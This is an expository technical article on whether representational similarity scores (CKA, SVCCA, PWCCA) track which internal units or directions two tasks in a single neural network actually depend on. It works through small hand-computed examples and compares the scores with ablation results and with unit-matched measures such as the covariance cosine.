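# Whether CKA and canonical correlation scores track functional overlap between tasks in one network

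## What would it mean for two tasks to overlap inside one network?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) are scores for comparing the internal activity of artificial neural networks. Each takes two recordings of activity and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the recordings match in every respect the score takes into account. Researchers mostly use these scores to compare two separately trained networks or two layers of one network. One could also use them to compare two tasks that a single network performs, and read a high score as a sign that the tasks share internal machinery. Whether a high score supports that reading depends first on what "overlap" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

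### One network, two questions

A neural network consists of many simple computing elements called units. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* (Scholte, Losch and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit as taking a weighted sum of its inputs and passing the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the final layer's answers.

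Suppose a small network receives photographs with a few letters printed across each one, along with two extra inputs called the cue. The right answer is the object in the photograph when the cue is (1, 0) and the letters when it is (0, 1). Both tasks use the same pictures, weights and output units. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) describes a network of this kind that adds or multiplies two-digit numbers, with 40 inputs that encode the digits and two that specify the operation. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on 15 tasks, using a cue with one entry per task.

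For a layer of 100 units and a set of 1,000 pictures, we can run every picture with the object cue and record the activations in a table with one row per picture and one column per unit. This 1,000 by 100 table is the activation matrix X. Running the same pictures with the letter cue gives a second matrix, Y, so row 12 of both matrices belongs to the same picture. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define the activation matrix in the same way in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, though they assume that the two matrices come from different networks or different layers. The pairing of rows is also standard. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* that studies measuring similarity typically present the same stimuli to both systems.

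### Similar activity, shared dependence, and effects on learning

Representational overlap is similarity between X and Y as tables of numbers. The activity patterns are similar if, across the whole set, pairs of photographs that produce nearly the same activations under the object cue also do so under the letter cue. CKA and the canonical correlation scores measure different versions of this similarity.

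Functional overlap is the degree to which two tasks depend on the same units or directions, so that removing or changing these affects both. To measure it, researchers use ablation: they silence a part of the network and see what each task loses. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes the procedure for a network with five tasks. The researchers clamped the activity of every unit in one cluster to zero for the entire trial, ran all five tasks, and compared completion rate and accuracy with those of the intact network. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the loss as a formula,

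Acc(θ, test) − Acc(M(θ, c), test),

where θ stands for the network, c for a group of units, and M for the operation that drops the group. With two tasks one computes the difference twice, once on each task's test set.

If dropping one group of units lowers accuracy by 30 points on the object task and 28 on the letter task, the tasks share that group. Suppose instead that dropping one group lowers accuracy by 30 points on the object task and 1 on the letter task, while dropping another group does the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as the best evidence that two functions rely on separable machinery. Finding only the group that mainly affects the object task would be much weaker evidence, because that task might be more sensitive to any damage.

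The definition mentions units *or directions*, and two tasks can overlap completely when measured by units but not at all when measured by directions. Suppose a layer has only two units. The object task needs a number *a*, the letter task needs a number *b*, and the network has learned to store *a + b* in the first unit and *a − b* in the second. Silencing either unit ruins both tasks, because neither number can be recovered from the remaining unit alone. But increasing *a* raises both units equally, while increasing *b* raises the first and lowers the second. The two numbers therefore lie along different directions in the space of activations, and removing the direction for *a* damages only the object task.

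Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found a milder form of this in trained networks. They compared two of their networks' 11 tasks that had no computational requirements in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with softplus units, whose outputs never fall below zero, 74 percent of units specialised in one of the two tasks, and removing units by task gave a double dissociation that scored 0.59 on their index. In networks with tanh units, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, only 30 percent of units specialised, and the index for removing units was 0.00. Saha and colleagues then looked for a rotation of the layer's coordinates that would separate the tasks, set one block of the new coordinates to zero at every time step, and rotated back. The index rose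 to 0.37, and to 0.47 when they no longer required the new axes to be at right angles.

So two tasks in a tanh network may share all of its units without sharing all of its directions. The separation is still weaker than in the softplus networks, where a rotation gave 0.73. Because the researchers optimised the rotation to separate the tasks, the experiment shows that separable directions exist in the layer, but not how much of the layer's ordinary activity lies along them.

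Overlap can also change from one stage of processing to the next. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on two memory tasks with identical stimuli. In one, the correct response after a delay points toward the remembered stimulus, and in the other it points the opposite way. While the stimulus was on, the cue sent the activity toward a different stable state for each task. After the stimulus ended, both tasks used the same ring of stable states, with a place on the ring for each response direction. To test whether this reuse came from a shortage of units, they also trained networks nearly ten times larger and without noise, and found the same kind of sharing.

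The overlap between two tasks also depends on the layer, so any value for it has to specify one. Scholte and colleagues trained image networks on photographs with letter overlays, much like those in the example above, but these networks gave both answers at once through two separate output layers. They estimated each unit's contribution to each task. Sharing between the object and letter tasks mostly declined toward the higher layers, but it stayed high throughout for two related tasks, naming an object's broad category and its narrow one. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* reports that the network for addition and multiplication shares more in its input and output layers than in between. The results probably differ near the output because only the arithmetic network uses the same output units for both tasks.

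The remaining sense of overlap is about learning. Interference is a loss of performance on one task caused by learning or performing another, and transfer is the corresponding gain. When a network learns a new task after an old one, training also changes the weights that the old task depends on, so performance on the old task drops. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. But shared features can help as well as hurt, as Scholte and colleagues point out. Edge detectors are useful for recognizing both objects and letters, so a network that has them for one task has a head start on the other. Alternating between the tasks at a very low learning rate reduces forgetting, though it makes training slower. The same two tasks, sharing the same units, can therefore interfere badly under one training schedule and hardly at all under another. Functional overlap makes interference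 possible, but it does not determine how large the effect is or even whether one task hurts or helps the other.

### Information that is there and information that is used

Representational overlap does not establish functional overlap, because a layer may contain information that the network does not use. The tool that most encourages people to assume otherwise is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input. Its prediction is g(Wh + b), where h is a row of the activation matrix, W and b are the probe's learned parameters, and g turns the result into a choice of class. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts well, the property is decodable from the layer.

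Decodable information need not affect the output. In the example network, the letters are in the picture whichever cue is on. Early layers pass them along, and a probe could probably recover them from X, the matrix for the *object* task, even if no later layer uses them in that task. Training optimizes the final answer and puts no direct pressure on the network to remove harmless information from a middle layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early source for the method, describes any linear separability in the intermediate layers as a by-product of training for the last one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns of "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

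Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless for the task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision. They then trained a small nonlinear probe to tell past from present. For one of their sentence encoders, the probe reached 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent when the training sentences varied in tense and 50 percent for always guessing one class. Much of the tense information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the same encoder started from random word vectors, probe accuracy fell to about 61 percent.

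That experiment shows that a representation can contain information the network doesn't use. Ablation can also show which parts of a representation affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activations into thousands of separate features. Only 22 features were among both the 200 most aligned with the probe and the 200 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features from both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. Across five repetitions the gap was narrower, with about 10.5 percent flipped by removing shared features and 5.9 percent by removing probe-only features.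 The probe-only features were therefore roughly half as effective as the shared ones, and the probe's accuracy could not have been used to tell the two groups apart.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe may also miss information that a nonlinear one recovers, so a linear probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent.

With two tasks, X and Y come from the same photographs, and both may carry much information about those photographs that only one task, or neither, uses. A score computed from X and Y does not take the later layers into account, so it cannot separate the activity that the tasks use from the rest.

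### Why anyone wants a score

Even if ablation measures the overlap of interest, it can require a lot of computation. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained single networks on 20 tasks in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*. In a network with 256 units, silencing each unit in turn and testing all 20 tasks takes 5,120 evaluations. Silencing single units is often not enough, because a network can have redundant units. Scholte and colleagues found that most units in the later layers of their image networks contributed little when removed alone, which they attributed to the abundance of units and to a training method that discourages units from relying on one another. Silencing every pair of units in the 256-unit network would take more than 650,000 evaluations, and there are infinitely many directions in activation space to silence. *Sparsity-driven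 emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports how silencing individual weights affected each of five tasks, but the network had three hidden layers and was built for the study.

Some methods need fewer interventions. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a search through GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that used gradients to find which components mattered to each of 12 tasks and intervened only to check the candidates. The search found one set of components that all 12 tasks relied on, and others specific to a family of tasks or a single task. Similarity scores take even less work. They need one recording per task and no intervention, so 20 recordings are enough to compare all 190 pairs of 20 tasks.

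Activity alone can tell us something about dependence. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports a correlation of −0.61 between the activation of face-selective units in a vision network and the effect on recognition of silencing them. When units specialise that clearly, their activity is a fair guide to what ablation will do. However, units do not always specialise, as the tanh networks show.

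A reliable score would help three groups. Engineers who build one network for several tasks have to decide which tasks should share layers and at what depth they should split. Researchers who study forgetting would like to know which old tasks are at risk before they train on a new one. Auditors may want to know what a network has learned, especially whether one ability can be removed or altered without damaging another.

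All three require the score to be high when two tasks depend on the same machinery and low when they do not. Researchers who compare separate networks have a related check, but it does not carry over to two tasks in one network. Klabunde and colleagues use "functional similarity" to mean similarity of outputs. They observe that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their activity must normally differ at some layer, so a good measure should register the difference. Two tasks in one network give different outputs by design, so a low score near the output is expected. It does not show whether the tasks diverged early or late, or shared most of their machinery on the way.

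Similarity scores have to be checked against ablation instead. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (Hayne, Jung and Carter, 2024) does this for altered copies of a representation, ablating groups of units to test whether the scores follow the change in the network's performance or only the change in what a linear decoder can recover. A test for two tasks would fix a layer and a kind of removal, either groups of units or directions. If the scores track functional overlap, pairs of tasks that are impaired by the same removals should score higher than pairs impaired by different ones. A score that is high only because both tasks used the same photographs would lead a researcher studying forgetting to guard against interference that never occurs. For an auditor, the more serious error is a low score for two tasks that share a small but necessary set of directions, since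 removing one ability would then unexpectedly break the other.

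## How are CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA calculated?

We calculate all three scores from the two activation matrices, X for the object task and Y for the letter task. We first subtract each column's mean, so that every unit's activations average to zero over the pictures. This removes any constant difference in a unit's activity between the two cues. CKA then compares the similarities between pictures in X with those in Y, while SVCCA and PWCCA compare combinations of units in X with combinations of units in Y.

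Four pictures and two units are enough to do every calculation by hand. Take three patterns of activation over the four pictures:

f = (1, 1, −1, −1)
g = (1, −1, 1, −1)
h = (1, −1, −1, 1)

Each pattern sums to zero, so it is already centred. The dot product of any two different patterns is 0, so they are uncorrelated, and the dot product of a pattern with itself is 4. Let X = [2f, g] for the object task and Y = [f, h] for the letter task. The first unit follows f in both tasks, but twice as strongly in the object task. The second unit follows g in the object task and h in the letter task.

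### Linear CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA as a way to compare neural networks. The calculation starts with a Gram matrix for each task, which is the table of dot products between the activation vectors of every two pictures. In X the four pictures have the activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first row of its Gram matrix, XX', is 5, 3, −3, −5. The first row of Y's Gram matrix, YY', is 2, 0, −2, 0. Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding gives 10 + 0 + 6 + 0 = 16. The other three rows each give 16 as well, for a total of 64. The total is large when pictures with similar activations in one task also have similar activations in the other.

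A quicker way to get the same total is to compute ||Y'X||², where ||M|| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Y'X holds the dot product of each unit's column in Y with each unit's column in X. Here the only nonzero entry is the dot product of f and 2f, which is 8, and 8² = 64. Comparing pairs of pictures therefore gives the same number as comparing pairs of units.

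What remains is to normalise it, so that the strength of the activations drops out and identical matrices score 1:

linear CKA = ||Y'X||² / (||X'X|| ||Y'Y||)

X'X is diagonal with entries 16 and 4, so its norm is √272, about 16.49. Y'Y is diagonal with entries 4 and 4, so its norm is √32, about 5.66. The score is 64 / (16.49 × 5.66) = 0.69.

The CKA formula is much older than its use for comparing neural network representations. Kornblith and colleagues credit it to work on kernel methods by Cristianini and colleagues (2002) and Cortes and colleagues (2012). They also note that linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, from 1976, and Tucker's congruence coefficient, from 1951.

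### CKA with other kernels

A kernel is a function that measures how alike two activation vectors are, and the dot product is the simplest one. For any kernel, let K be the table of similarities between pictures in X and L the table for Y. The general form of CKA uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues devised in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent:

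HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Here n is the number of pictures, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H is the centring matrix, which is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry. Multiplying a table by H on both sides removes its row and column means. The factor (n − 1)² cancels in the second line, and using dot products gives the linear formula above.

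The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−||xᵢ − xⱼ||² / (2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical activation vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, separately for each matrix. In the four-picture example, RBF CKA is 0.79 when σ is 0.8 of the median distance and 0.91 when it is 0.4. It rises because with a narrow bandwidth each picture resembles little besides itself, and that is true in both tasks. A very wide bandwidth brings the score back to the linear 0.69. Four pictures exaggerate the effect, but an RBF score published without its bandwidth is hard to interpret. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and mainly used the linear one.

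### Canonical correlations and their mean

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) goes back to a 1936 paper by the statistician Harold Hotelling. We look for one weighted combination of the columns of X and one of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all choices of weights w and v.

Then we find the next most correlated pair, requiring each new combination to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same matrix. We repeat this until the smaller matrix has no dimensions left. Each of the resulting correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … is no larger than the one before it.

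In practice, one computes the canonical correlations without a search. One first replaces X with Q_X = X(X'X)^(−1/2), which has uncorrelated columns of length 1 that span the same patterns, and replaces Y with Q_Y in the same way. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_Y'Q_X. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and the singular values are the amounts of stretch.

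In the example, Q_X is [f/2, g/2] and Q_Y is [f/2, h/2]. Both contain the pattern f, so ρ₁ = 1. The remaining patterns, g and h, are uncorrelated, so ρ₂ = 0. Mean CCA is the average of the two correlations, 0.50. The pattern f was twice as strong in X, but this doesn't affect the score because converting X to Q_X removed the factor of 2. Some papers average the squared correlations instead, which also gives 0.50 here but generally gives a lower number.

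### SVCCA

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first keeps just enough of each matrix's largest principal components to explain 99 percent of its variance, then computes the mean canonical correlation between the reduced matrices. In X, the components 2f and g explain 80 and 20 percent of the variance, and in Y, the components f and h explain 50 percent each. All four components are kept, so the SVCCA score is 0.50, the same as mean CCA.

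SVCCA uses CCA because CCA can compare layers and networks whose units have no natural correspondence. It removes low-variance components first to address a weakness of CCA, which the SVCCA paper illustrates with three imaginary layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C have 200 dimensions each, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B but useful in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, although A captures everything of value in B and only part of what is useful in C. Removing low-variance components would distinguish the two cases if noise has low variance and useful activity does not.

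Raghu and colleagues found some evidence that networks don't need most of their dimensions. They trained two image networks from different random starting weights and used SVCCA to find the best-matched directions in a layer of 512 units. When they restricted the layer to the first 25 of these directions, accuracy was nearly the same as with the whole layer.

Published SVCCA values can be hard to compare for two reasons. First, the main text of the SVCCA paper keeps enough components to explain 99 percent of the variance, but its appendix applies the threshold to the sum of the singular values, and variance is proportional to their squares. With singular values of 10 and 1, the largest component holds 99.0 percent of the variance but only 91 percent of the sum, so the variance rule keeps one component and the sum rule keeps both. Second, the paper divides the sum of correlations by the size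 of the smaller layer, while Kornblith and colleagues divide by the number of components kept. If two layers of 100 units keep 20 components each, with correlations that average 0.9, dividing by layer size gives 0.18 and dividing by components kept gives 0.90. Dividing by components kept fits the description "mean canonical correlation" and is the method assumed here.

### PWCCA

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept the canonical correlations but replaced the plain average with a weighted one. Let cᵢ be the i-th canonical combination of the columns of X, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the column of unit j. Then

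αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨cᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The weight αᵢ grows with the amount of the units' activity that lies along the i-th combination.

For X, the combination f/2 has a dot product of 4 with the column 2f and 0 with g, so its weight is 4. The combination g/2 gets a weight of 2. The score is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 0.67. If we take the weights from Y instead, f/2 and h/2 both get 2, and the score is 0.50. Both values are valid, and they differ because f is stronger in the object task, so more of that task's activity follows the shared pattern. Morcos and colleagues mention the asymmetry in a footnote, and Kornblith and colleagues avoided it in their experiments by adding the two versions. For two tasks it seems better to report both, since a single value doesn't show which task supplied the weights.

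Morcos and colleagues used a weighted mean because a plain mean gives every canonical direction the same influence, whether or not the network needs it. When they compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, many of the canonical correlations were still changing well after performance had levelled off, which suggested that the directions behind them were noise. They then picked out the 100 directions that had settled earliest, which stayed stable through the rest of training, and the 100 that had settled least, which kept changing.

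Morcos and colleagues also built an artificial test with 200 units and 2,000 inputs, in which the two matrices shared some signal dimensions and the rest were unrelated noise. As the share of signal fell, the plain mean fell too, PWCCA stayed largely stable, and SVCCA was in between. The noise was weaker than the signal, so weighting by strength was almost certain to help. They defend this choice by arguing that unneeded parts of real networks also tend to be weak. The test doesn't cover strong activity that the network never uses.

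PWCCA is also closely related to linear regression. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations in its formula gives the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. In the example, regressing X on Y explains 0.80 of X's variance, and regressing Y on X explains 0.50 of Y's.

### How variance enters CKA

The singular value decomposition also shows what separates linear CKA from CCA. Decompose the centred X, and let uᵢ be the pattern that its i-th principal component follows over the pictures, scaled to length 1. Let λᵢ be the squared singular value, which is proportional to the variance of that component. For Y, call the patterns tⱼ and the squared singular values μⱼ. With p for the number of units in the smaller matrix, Kornblith and colleagues derive

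mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, tⱼ⟩² / p

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, tⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² × √Σⱼμⱼ²)

Both formulas sum the squared correlations between the principal components of X and those of Y. CCA weights every pair of components equally, while CKA weights each pair by the product of their variances, so a few high-variance components can largely determine the CKA score.

In the example, the only match is f with f, and its term is 16 × 4 = 64, as before. Suppose the object task doubled g instead of f, so that X = [f, 2g]. The match is still perfect, but its term is now 4 × 4 = 16, and linear CKA drops from 0.69 to 0.17. PWCCA weighted by X drops from 0.67 to 0.33, while mean CCA and SVCCA stay at 0.50.

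Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret the two sums in terms of linear readouts. For a target that assigns one number to each picture, they fit one linear readout from X and another from Y, with a penalty on large weights. The dot product of the two readouts measures their agreement. Its average over random targets, once normalised, is exactly linear CKA. Penalising the strength of the readout's output instead of its weights gives mean squared CCA. In the example, f is the only one of the three patterns that can be read from both matrices.

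This comes closer to function than a comparison of geometry does, but the targets are random, and their values for different pictures are uncorrelated. "Which object is it?" and "which letters are they?" therefore get no more weight than any arbitrary labelling of the pictures. Harvey and colleagues note that one could instead fix the target and measure agreement for that target alone, which might well be more useful for comparing two tasks.

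### A related distance, and a warning about notation

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, report these scores as distances (1 minus the score), so the CKA of 0.69 would appear as 0.31. They and Morcos and colleagues also put units in rows and inputs in columns, which transposes the matrices in every formula but doesn't change the resulting values.

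Ding and colleagues compare the scores with an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It is the distance that remains between two matrices after the best rotation of one onto the other, and its square is

||X||² + ||Y||² − 2||Y'X||\*

where ||M||\* is the sum of the singular values of M. They first divide each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm, which puts the squared distance between 0 and 2. The example gives 0.74. Linear CKA uses the same table Y'X but adds up the *squares* of its singular values, so strong matches dominate CKA more than they dominate the Procrustes distance.

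### What leaves each score unchanged

Choosing a score means choosing which differences between X and Y to ignore. Kornblith and colleagues classify the scores by which of three kinds of change leave them unaffected. A rotation turns the cloud of activation vectors without changing the distances between them, and the term here includes reflections and reorderings of the units. Uniform scaling multiplies a whole matrix by one positive number. An invertible linear map mixes the units in a way that another linear map can undo, so it can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

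| Score | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| RBF CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged if σ follows the median distance | Changes |
| Mean CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SVCCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged only if the cut keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |

A score marked "unchanged" stays the same even when X and Y undergo different rotations, scalings or maps. The PWCCA entries describe changes to the matrix that supplies the weights. Each weight is a sum of absolute values over individual units, and rotation changes that sum. For example, the absolute values in (1, 0) sum to 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which sums to 1.41. Klabunde and colleagues also list PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the units, but that must be a mistake, since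 a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a good score should stay the same under rotation and uniform scaling, but not under every invertible linear map. At a minimum, reordering the units should not change the score, because their numbering is arbitrary. Rotations more generally preserve all dot products and distances between examples. They also don't affect training by gradient descent, provided that the starting weights favour no direction. Kornblith and colleagues give little argument for ignoring uniform scaling beyond saying that one expects it.

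There are two objections to making a score invariant to all invertible linear maps. The practical one is that such a score provably cannot distinguish between layers with at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. The deeper one is that it matters how much a layer's activations vary along each direction. Gradient descent learns first along directions of high variance, so stretching a layer changes what the network learns. Networks trained from different starting weights also develop similar large principal components, and image-generation methods rely on distances between activation vectors. A score that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same value whether two networks agree only in their large components or only in their small ones.

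They supported this with a test on ten image networks that differed only in their starting weights, measuring how often each score rated the layer at the same depth in another network as the most similar. Linear CKA did so 99.3 percent of the time, the better version of SVCCA 15.1 percent and PWCCA 11.1 percent. With Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, all the scores did reasonably well, and PWCCA did better than linear CKA at some points in the network. This test can't be used for two tasks in one network, because there is no correct match to check the scores against.

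Kornblith and colleagues attribute to Raghu and colleagues the opposing argument that a similarity score should disregard invertible linear maps because a network can absorb them. If a layer's activations change from X to XA and the next layer's weights change from W to A⁻¹W, the product XW and the output stay the same. This is a fair reason to disregard A when comparing two networks, since each has its own next layer to make the correction. Two tasks in one network share the same W, which cannot undo one map for the first task's activations, X, and a different map for the second's, Y. The same limit applies to the separate rotations that CKA disregards.

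## What do the scores compare when both tasks run in the same network?

CKA and the canonical correlation scores match the rows of X with the rows of Y but leave the columns unmatched. This suits two separate networks, which can receive the same pictures but have no units in common. When one network performs both tasks, the columns already match, because column 5 holds the activations of unit 5 in both matrices. The scores don't use this match, and they still need matched rows, which the researcher has to arrange.

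### Which rows belong together

The cleanest design is the one used so far, in which the network receives every picture under both cues, so the rows of X and Y can be paired by picture. A score from arbitrarily paired rows is meaningless, because reordering the rows of one matrix can change the score even though the network's activity is the same. In the four-picture example, with X = [2f, g] and Y = [f, h], linear CKA is 0.69 and the mean canonical correlation is 0.50. Swapping the last two rows of Y turns h into g and leaves f unchanged, which raises linear CKA to 0.86 and the mean canonical correlation to 1. Swapping the middle two rows of the original Y instead turns f into g and leaves h unchanged, which lowers linear CKA to 0.17 and leaves the mean canonical correlation at 0.50.

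Many pairs of tasks cannot share their inputs, so their rows must be matched in another way, such as by condition. In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) recorded from the motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement, while monkeys used the wrist to reach targets in several ways, such as pressing without moving or moving against an elastic load. They paired trials with the same target. When one task had targets in two dimensions and the other in only one, they matched targets by horizontal position.

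If two tasks use different photographs of the same ten animals, we can also average the activations for each animal and let row k stand for animal k. This compares only how the classes relate to one another and loses all variation within a class. It also leaves just ten rows, which span at most nine dimensions after centring. If nine or more units vary independently in both tasks, every canonical correlation is therefore 1, whatever the tasks are.

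Activity in brains and recurrent networks unfolds over time, so researchers can also pair time points. Gallego and colleagues did this within each trial, using windows of 700 or 1,000 milliseconds. In one pair of tasks, the monkeys either moved a ball or squeezed a tube. The ball task had no targets, so the rows could be matched only by time within the trial. This is a weak basis for comparison, because activity patterns that depend on time alone can be shared across tasks. In the wrist tasks, the researchers found such patterns, which were almost identical for every target and task. These patterns produce correlations between rows even if the tasks have nothing else in common.

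Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, largely avoided the problem when they looked for the directions in which neural activity varied. Monkeys reached for four different objects, and the researchers analysed the differences in activity among the four movements at each millisecond, which removed any activity that all four shared at that moment.

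When a network performs all its tasks in one pass without a task cue, each layer has a single activation matrix, so comparing any two tasks means comparing that matrix with itself, and all the scores are 1. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* describes such a network, which takes two numbers and applies five arithmetic rules to them, with a separate block of outputs for each rule. The researchers instead computed CKA between layers and found that the hidden layers stayed highly similar to one another. Yet when they kept only the weights that mattered most for one rule, the network retained much more of its accuracy on that rule than on the others. The rules therefore depended on different weights even though they shared all of the activity. Scores between tasks would also be 1 in the image networks of Scholte and colleagues, which name the object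 and the letters at the same time.

### One pattern on different units

Even with perfectly paired rows, the scores can be as high as possible for two tasks that share no units. Suppose a layer has four units and Z is a centred table of two activity patterns, such as [f, g]. The object task carries Z on units 1 and 2, and the letter task carries the same Z on units 3 and 4:

X = [Z, 0]
Y = [0, Z]

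The zeros stand for silent units. Silent units add nothing to a dot product between pictures, so the two Gram matrices are equal:

XX' = ZZ' = YY'

Linear CKA is therefore 1. RBF CKA is also 1, because the distances between pictures are the same in both tasks. We drop the silent columns before computing the canonical correlations because they have no variance. The remaining columns are Z in both tasks, so every canonical correlation is 1, and so are SVCCA and PWCCA.

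Silencing units 1 and 2 turns X into a table of zeros and leaves Y unchanged. The object task loses everything this layer contributed to it, while the letter task is unaffected.

Y is X with its units reordered, and the scores are designed to ignore unit order. But within one network, unit 1 is the same unit under both cues, and ablation acts on particular units.

The two tasks can also overlap partially. Suppose the object task carries a pattern f along a unit column vector w, and the letter task carries f along another unit column vector v, at an angle θ to w. Then X = fw' and Y = fv', and all the scores are 1 at every angle. But if we remove the direction w from the layer, the letter task loses a share cos²θ of its variance, which is all of it at 0 degrees, a quarter at 60 degrees and none at 90 degrees.

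### Different patterns along one direction

The opposite failure occurs when two tasks use the same direction for unrelated information. Suppose half of the photographs show animals and half show vehicles, half of the letters are vowels and half are consonants, and all four combinations are equally common. In the object task, activity along w is +1 for an animal and −1 for a vehicle. In the letter task, activity along the same direction is +1 for a vowel and −1 for a consonant. With one picture of each combination, these are the patterns f and g from before:

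X = fw'
Y = gw'

Their dot product g'f is 0, so

Y'X = w(g'f)w' = 0.

Linear CKA and the only canonical correlation are both 0. Removing w from the layer replaces X with X(I − ww') and Y with Y(I − ww'), where I is the identity matrix. Both become all zeros, so each task loses everything it had in this layer, although the scores suggested that the tasks had nothing in common.

Something close to this case occurs in the final layer of any cued network that uses the same output units for two unrelated answers. If one output unit means "animal" under one cue and "vowel" under the other, both tasks depend on that unit, but its activity in one task does not predict its activity in the other.

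### Measures that keep the units matched

We can avoid both failures by comparing the tasks' covariance matrices, X'X and Y'Y. (Dividing by the number of pictures would make them true covariances but would not change the result.) Each has one row and one column per unit, and its entries record which units vary and which vary together. The cosine between them is

covariance cosine = tr(X'XY'Y) / (||X'X|| ||Y'Y||).

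This is nearly the formula for linear CKA. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially the angle between two Gram matrices, while here we take the angle between two covariance matrices. The denominators are equal, but the numerators differ. CKA uses ||Y'X||², where Y'X is a units-by-units matrix whose entries are sums over matched pictures. The covariance cosine uses ||XY'||², where XY' is a pictures-by-pictures matrix whose entries are sums over matched units. It therefore doesn't need paired inputs, so we could compute it for an object task and a letter task with entirely different pictures.

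When the two tasks carry one pattern along directions separated by an angle θ, the covariance cosine is cos²θ. This equals the share of variance that the letter task loses when we remove the object task's direction. With more directions, the covariance cosine and the share of variance lost are no longer exactly equal.

Principal angles are an older way to compare directions. We take the m largest principal components of each task as directions in the space of units and make them the columns of two matrices, W_A for the object task and W_B for the letter task. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one task's subspace and any direction in the other's. Each later angle is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. *JIVEAdapter* (2026) gives the standard result, from Björck and Golub (1973), that the cosines of these angles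 are the singular values of W_A'W_B.

Canonical correlations come from the same operation as principal angles, applied to patterns over pictures instead of directions over units. Both measures give every retained direction equal influence, while the covariance cosine and linear CKA give more influence to directions with high variance.

| Example | Linear CKA | Mean canonical correlation | Covariance cosine | Mean cosine of principal angles |
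|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern, different units | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Different patterns, same direction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The four-picture example | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1 |

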